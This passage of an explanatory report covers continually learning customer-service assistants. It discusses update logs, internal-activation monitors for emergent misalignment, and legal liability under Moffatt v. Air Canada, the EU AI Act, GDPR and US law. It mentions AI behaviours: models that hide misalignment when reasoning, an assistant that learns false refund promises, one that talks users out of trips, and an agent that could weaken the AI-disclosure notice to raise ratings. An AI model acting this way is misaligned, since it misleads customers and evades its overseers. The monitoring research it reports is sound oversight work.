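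The log can also help flag suspicious updates early. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) describes a tool that scores edits to agents' skill files by whether they make the agent seek more sensitive data. It got the direction right in 91.2% of 68 edits, compared with 63.2% for keyword rules and 100% for GPT-5.4. The researchers wrote these edits to be clearly better or worse, so real ones would be harder to score. They also suggest storing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each file and referring to it in the next check, so that if somebody quietly alters an old version, the fingerprints no longer match.

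A detailed log is itself a store of personal data. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that even timestamps and activity details could help to identify users. The shop can limit the risk by putting conversation numbers in the update records and keeping the text elsewhere, under stricter access. (How long it must keep such records is a legal question for the next section.)

### Checks inside the model

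Barez's essay compares behavioural tests of a model that keeps learning to a driving test for a car that later rebuilds its own engine. Inspecting the model's internal workings would be like checking that the brakes are still connected. In principle, such inspections could run on every update and detect damage before the model's behaviour changes. The essay calls this a research gap, but later work has tested how well the idea works.

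Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, looked for training that makes a model behave dangerously on unrelated questions. For each of seven traits, such as honesty and power-seeking, they gave a model instructions that encouraged the trait and others that discouraged it, and recorded its internal activity. The difference between the two averages gives a direction d. At each checkpoint k during later training, the reading for that trait is

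(hₖ − h₀) · d

where h₀ is the model's average activity on 115 neutral prompts before training and hₖ is the average at the checkpoint. A second program turns the seven readings into an estimate of how often the model gives misaligned answers.

On 468 checkpoints from training data it hadn't seen, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. It did better than the persona vectors that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, adapted here to follow a single "evil" direction. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it detected the danger no later than the behavioural test did. The main experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and the monitor may need recalibrating for a different model or training method.

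Kaplan's experiments show both the value and the weakness of such readings. A model trained on medical advice that was 75% harmful looked normal when it reasoned before answering. On questions about its own power and resources, it did only 1.2 points worse than a model trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it did 30.4 points worse. The internal reading for power-seeking had already moved 71% of the way to that of a fully harmful model. But correct advice alone had moved it about twice as far as the harmful content then added. The reading therefore showed that training had changed the model, but a comparison with harmless training was needed to tell whether the change was bad.

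Measurements of a model's internals also do not reliably show which cases will go wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tried to predict which programming problems a new model version would fail after the old version had solved them. Measures of change inside the model mostly did little better than guessing.

These methods have detected broad misalignment in small open models that were deliberately trained on harmful data. The experiments did not test whether the methods can detect a growing habit of giving undue refunds, gradual changes learned from real customers, or a model that deliberately hides a change. They also looked for changes in the weights, whereas the operators of a refund assistant with frozen weights would mostly need to look for problems in its notes and instructions.

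A shop that rents its model usually can't see the model's internal activity. As a partial substitute, Kaplan suggests running the behavioural tests with reasoning both on and off. This also matters for any shop that shortens the assistant's reasoning to answer customers faster, because a version that passed with long reasoning may behave differently without it.

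## Legal duties when a deployed assistant changes

If the refund desk's assistant promises something the shop's policy forbids, the shop will probably be legally responsible for the promise, even if nobody at the shop wrote it. The best-known decision on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

### The airline and its chatbot

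Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a reduced bereavement fare on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that excluded requests after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada did not pay, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

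The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It considered a chatbot part of a company's website, and the company responsible for everything there, whether on a static page or in a chat.

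Moffatt won by proving the five elements of negligent misrepresentation: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, it gave wrong information, it hadn't taken reasonable care to make that information accurate, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and the reliance cost money. The correct rule on the linked page didn't help the airline, because customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another. With bereavement fares the flights would have cost C$979.48, so the damages were C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the award to C$812.02.

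Business Law Today points out that the *Moffatt* ruling was not a court decision and that courts elsewhere are free to ignore it. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the ruling an incremental step in law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools.

### A promise the assistant taught itself

Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't need to know. If a company is responsible for what its chatbot says, however the words were produced, it should also be responsible for a rule the assistant learned from customers. This is an inference, because the case didn't involve a learning assistant.

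Suppose the assistant has learned the false 60-day refund period described earlier. A customer asks on day 20 whether she can return her faulty kettle later. The assistant tells her she has 60 days, and she comes back on day 45. She would have returned the kettle in time if she had known the real limit, so she has lost $60. Another customer first asks on day 45 and gets the same wrong answer. He was already too late, so under the tribunal's reasoning he has probably lost nothing by relying on it. The customer who planted the false rule can hardly claim to have relied on it reasonably.

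The fact that an assistant learns matters most in deciding whether the company took reasonable care. A shop that tested each update and monitored the assistant for forbidden promises could offer its records as evidence of care, whereas Air Canada offered no such evidence. The same records would count against a shop if they showed that it left an alarm unanswered for three weeks.

EU consumer law gives buyers remedies for faulty goods for at least two years, so refusing a remedy after 30 days can follow the shop's written policy and still be unlawful. The policy check on stored lessons should therefore also cover the law of each country where the shop sells.

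### The EU AI Act

Several of the EU AI Act's provisions for systems that keep learning apply only to high-risk systems, and most customer-service assistants are not high-risk under the Act. High-risk systems include those used for hiring staff, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. A bank's assistant that assesses loan applicants would therefore be high-risk, while an assistant that answers questions and issues refunds normally isn't.

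The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the Act and postponed the main high-risk duties. As of December 2026 the position is:

| Rule | Whom it concerns | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | Any assistant | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people they face an AI (Article 50(1)) | Most assistants | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people about emotion recognition (Article 50(3)) | Companies that use it | 2 August 2026 |
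| Controlling feedback loops (Article 15(4)) | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk learning systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The refund notes in Shao and colleagues' simulation formed such a feedback loop, but it is less clear whether overgenerous refunds count as "biased" if the assistant is equally generous to everybody. Treating customers differently depending on their dialect or tone would be a much clearer case of bias.

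High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantial modification requires a new one. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a change that the first assessment didn't foresee or plan and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning there is an exception: changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count. (Article 43 itself isn't among the postponed provisions, but it checks requirements that are.)

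The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes the permitted learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That phrase is not limited to changes to a model's weights, so it also seems to cover an assistant with a frozen model and a growing memory, or one whose instructions are rewritten by an AI agent.

A high-risk system in service before the new dates stays outside these duties until its design changes significantly. This test will be hard to apply to an assistant that changes every week, because many updates will fall somewhere between a new note about delivery dates, which surely isn't a significant design change, and a new step that decides who gets credit, which surely is.

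### Emotion in a voice and sentiment in text

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The definition covers a voice-native model that interprets a caller's tone to detect frustration, but not a chat system that infers anger from the words "This is ridiculous". By the same logic, a phone assistant that works only from a transcript should also fall outside the definition.

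Using typing speed, one of the signals in Salesforce's *Reading the Room*, may subject a text assistant to legal restrictions. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices treat the way a person types as biometric data, but not the words they type.

Emotion recognition is on the Act's high-risk list, so a refund desk that analyses callers' voices for emotion could become high-risk even though handling refunds is not. Under Article 43, an outside body must carry out the assessment for systems in the biometrics group if the provider hasn't fully applied harmonised standards, or if none exist. A provider can sometimes avoid high-risk status by documenting that its system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people. The rule on profiling gives some legal support to Salesforce's advice against emotional profiles.

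The developer of such a system could specify in advance that learning may adjust the wording of apologies and the threshold for detecting frustration, as long as error rates for each group of callers stay within stated limits. An update that used the voice reading to judge whether a claim is honest would change the system's purpose and need a new assessment.

Inferring emotions at work is banned except for medical or safety reasons. The ban protects employees, so a call centre may analyse its customers' voices for emotion but not its staff's, even when both are on the same recording.

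### Rules that already bind ordinary assistants

Article 5 prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to decide and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It covers techniques with either that objective or that effect, so a company may breach it without intending to manipulate anyone. The booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to talk users out of their trips after an error. Losing a $60 refund is unlikely to count as significant harm, but an assistant that learned to talk people out of insurance claims might cause it.

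Article 50(1) matters more from day to day. It requires that people be told from the start of their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain this exception. Reed Smith's legal commentary, *Always read the label*, advises companies to assume that help-desk assistants won't qualify for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

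This duty falls on the provider, which is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A shop that commissions an assistant and presents it as its own may therefore be the provider as well as the deployer (the company that uses the system). Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, including on recorded calls analysed later.

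A learning loop could remove the notice by accident. If customers gave slightly better ratings when they thought they were chatting with a person, an agent that edits the instructions to raise ratings might shorten the notice or move it down. The shop can prevent this by having the chat window display the notice, where the assistant can't change it.

### Live conversations as training material

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, still applies alongside the AI Act. As of 1 July 2026, a proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

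Under the GDPR, a company needs a stated purpose for using personal data and a legal basis for each purpose. The customer with the kettle gave her details to get a refund. Using them to teach the assistant is a second purpose, and the shop must tell her about it. The shop can ask for her consent or rely on its legitimate interest in a better service, if the data are necessary for that and her interests don't outweigh the shop's. The EU's data protection authorities accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model under those conditions. Necessity is difficult to show here because the instruction "count the 30 days from delivery" is just as useful without her name.

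A vague notice may not be enough to obtain valid consent. In 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator fined ScatterLab, the company behind the chatbot Iruda, about 103 million won. Users of the company's other apps had accepted a policy that mentioned developing new services, but the regulator found that this was not valid consent to use their messages for Iruda.

Health details have stronger protection, so the shop would normally need the customer's explicit consent for the note that she has arthritis. Its legitimate interest wouldn't be enough. The 2026 amendments allow an exception for checking whether a system treats groups unequally, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The shop could use this to test whether the assistant's learning has disadvantaged a minority, but only if other data isn't enough, and it must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

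Customers can withdraw consent, object to the use of their data, or ask the company to erase it, and the company normally has a month to respond. Erasing a customer's data from the assistant's saved notes is far easier than removing it from the model's weights.

The GDPR also restricts decisions made solely by software if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Even when a contract or explicit consent allows such a decision, the customer can ask for a person to intervene, give her side and contest the result. Refusing a $60 refund is probably not significant enough, but refusing a large one or closing an account could be. The rule may still apply if an employee approves whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

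The same court ruled in 2025 that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to them. If the assistant has changed since the decision, the company needs update logs to identify which version made it. The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping these logs, so a company has to justify the period it chooses, for example by how long customers have to sue. Companies will have to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months.

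### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on customer-service AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies its ordinary ban on unfair or deceptive practices, so a false refund promise carries the same legal risk for a company whether software or an employee makes it. In 2024 the FTC warned that quietly changing privacy terms to permit AI training on customers' data could be deceptive.

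State rules go further on some points. Under Utah's 2024 AI law, a company accused of breaking consumer law can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the statement, which is close to the reasoning in Moffatt. Utah also requires companies to disclose the AI when a customer clearly asks. A 2025 Maine law prohibits chatbots that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are talking to a person, unless the company gives clear notice. California prohibits misleading people about a bot's identity to sell them something. Its newer safety law on companion chatbots exempts bots used only for customer service.

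State AI laws may not last in their present form. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, although it didn't repeal any.

Old wiretapping laws may matter more for an assistant that learns from conversations than new AI laws. California requires everyone on a confidential call to consent before a third party listens in. In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to companies including Verizon and Hulu sued over Google's call-centre AI. In February 2025 a federal court let the case proceed, partly because Google allegedly could use the calls to improve its own models. The court didn't decide whether Google had broken the law. But by its reasoning, a vendor that can learn from a shop's conversations looks like a third party listening in, unlike a vendor that only processes them for the shop, which looks more like a tool the shop is using.

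### Changes approved in advance

Medical devices offer a working model of permitted learning. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022 the law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. FDA guidance for AI devices, made final in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts, which a refund desk could copy:

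| Part of the plan | What the FDA expects | What a refund desk could write |
|---|---|---|
| Description of changes | A limited list of specific modifications | Wording of replies about late refunds, and new delivery facts |
| Protocol | Data, retraining, tests, pass marks and the way updates reach users | 200 hidden conversations with no forbidden payment or promise, then a staged release |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together | Shorter replies may cut handovers, so count handovers |

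The method is strong because the manufacturer sets the changes and pass marks before it sees any results. A shop can do the same. The third part would have caught something like Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code, which did harm in combination with other changes.

Other features don't carry over. No regulator reads a shop's plan, and the safeguard is much weaker if the shop can rewrite its own pass marks. An auditor or a large client could hold the plan instead. A program that looks for tumours also has a narrow output that doctors can check against biopsies, whereas an assistant can say almost anything, so nobody can list every bad sentence in advance. The plan works best for answers that can be checked, such as dates and amounts. Permission to "improve customer satisfaction" would be too open-ended to serve the plan's purpose.

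### When several parties shape the assistant

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), an essay in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that learning after release undermines two assumptions behind current regulation. One is that a model is a finished product. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both single out some models by the computing power used to train them. That measure and audits done before release both become poor guides to what a model can do if it keeps learning.

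The other assumption is that whoever understands a model also controls it. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that trains a model not to discriminate. A software company then adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate. It isn't obvious which of the three should pay. The agent caused the change without meaning to and has little ability to detect it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls the result, and the software company knows the industry's risks.

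Regulators could respond by monitoring individual copies of a model or by restricting how developers let models change. Wilf-Townsend notes that continuous monitoring could invade users' privacy. Regulating the developer's conduct instead of its product wouldn't solve the problem, since the important changes may happen after the developer has finished its work.

The essay is mainly about models whose weights change through use, and it acknowledges that such learning may turn out to be little more than better memory. The experiments on stored notes suggest that memory alone is enough to raise these questions. In another respect, customer service is an easier case than the insurance example. Vendors such as Sierra and Decagon run their clients' assistants, and the vendors' own AI agents draft many of the changes, so knowledge and control stay largely with the same company. They are much more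 separated when a shop downloads an open model and trains it on its own chats.

If other courts follow Moffatt, the customer claims from the shop, so it hardly matters to her how responsibility is divided. The dispute is then between the shop and its suppliers. For example, the vendor's agent might have written both a faulty instruction and the tests that passed it, a manager at the shop might have approved it with one click, and the model's developer might have changed the model a week earlier. A contract can settle in advance who pays if any of these causes a loss. It should also give the shop the vendor's test results and version records, because the shop can't show whose change caused the loss without them.

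Under the AI Act, a shop that changes an ordinary assistant's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The 2026 amendments require the original provider to then supply documentation, details of known failure modes and technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor of refund assistants has a strong incentive to include that restriction in its contract. If a shop's assistant then learned to detect anger in callers' voices, the shop would have to meet the provider's duties without the vendor's help.
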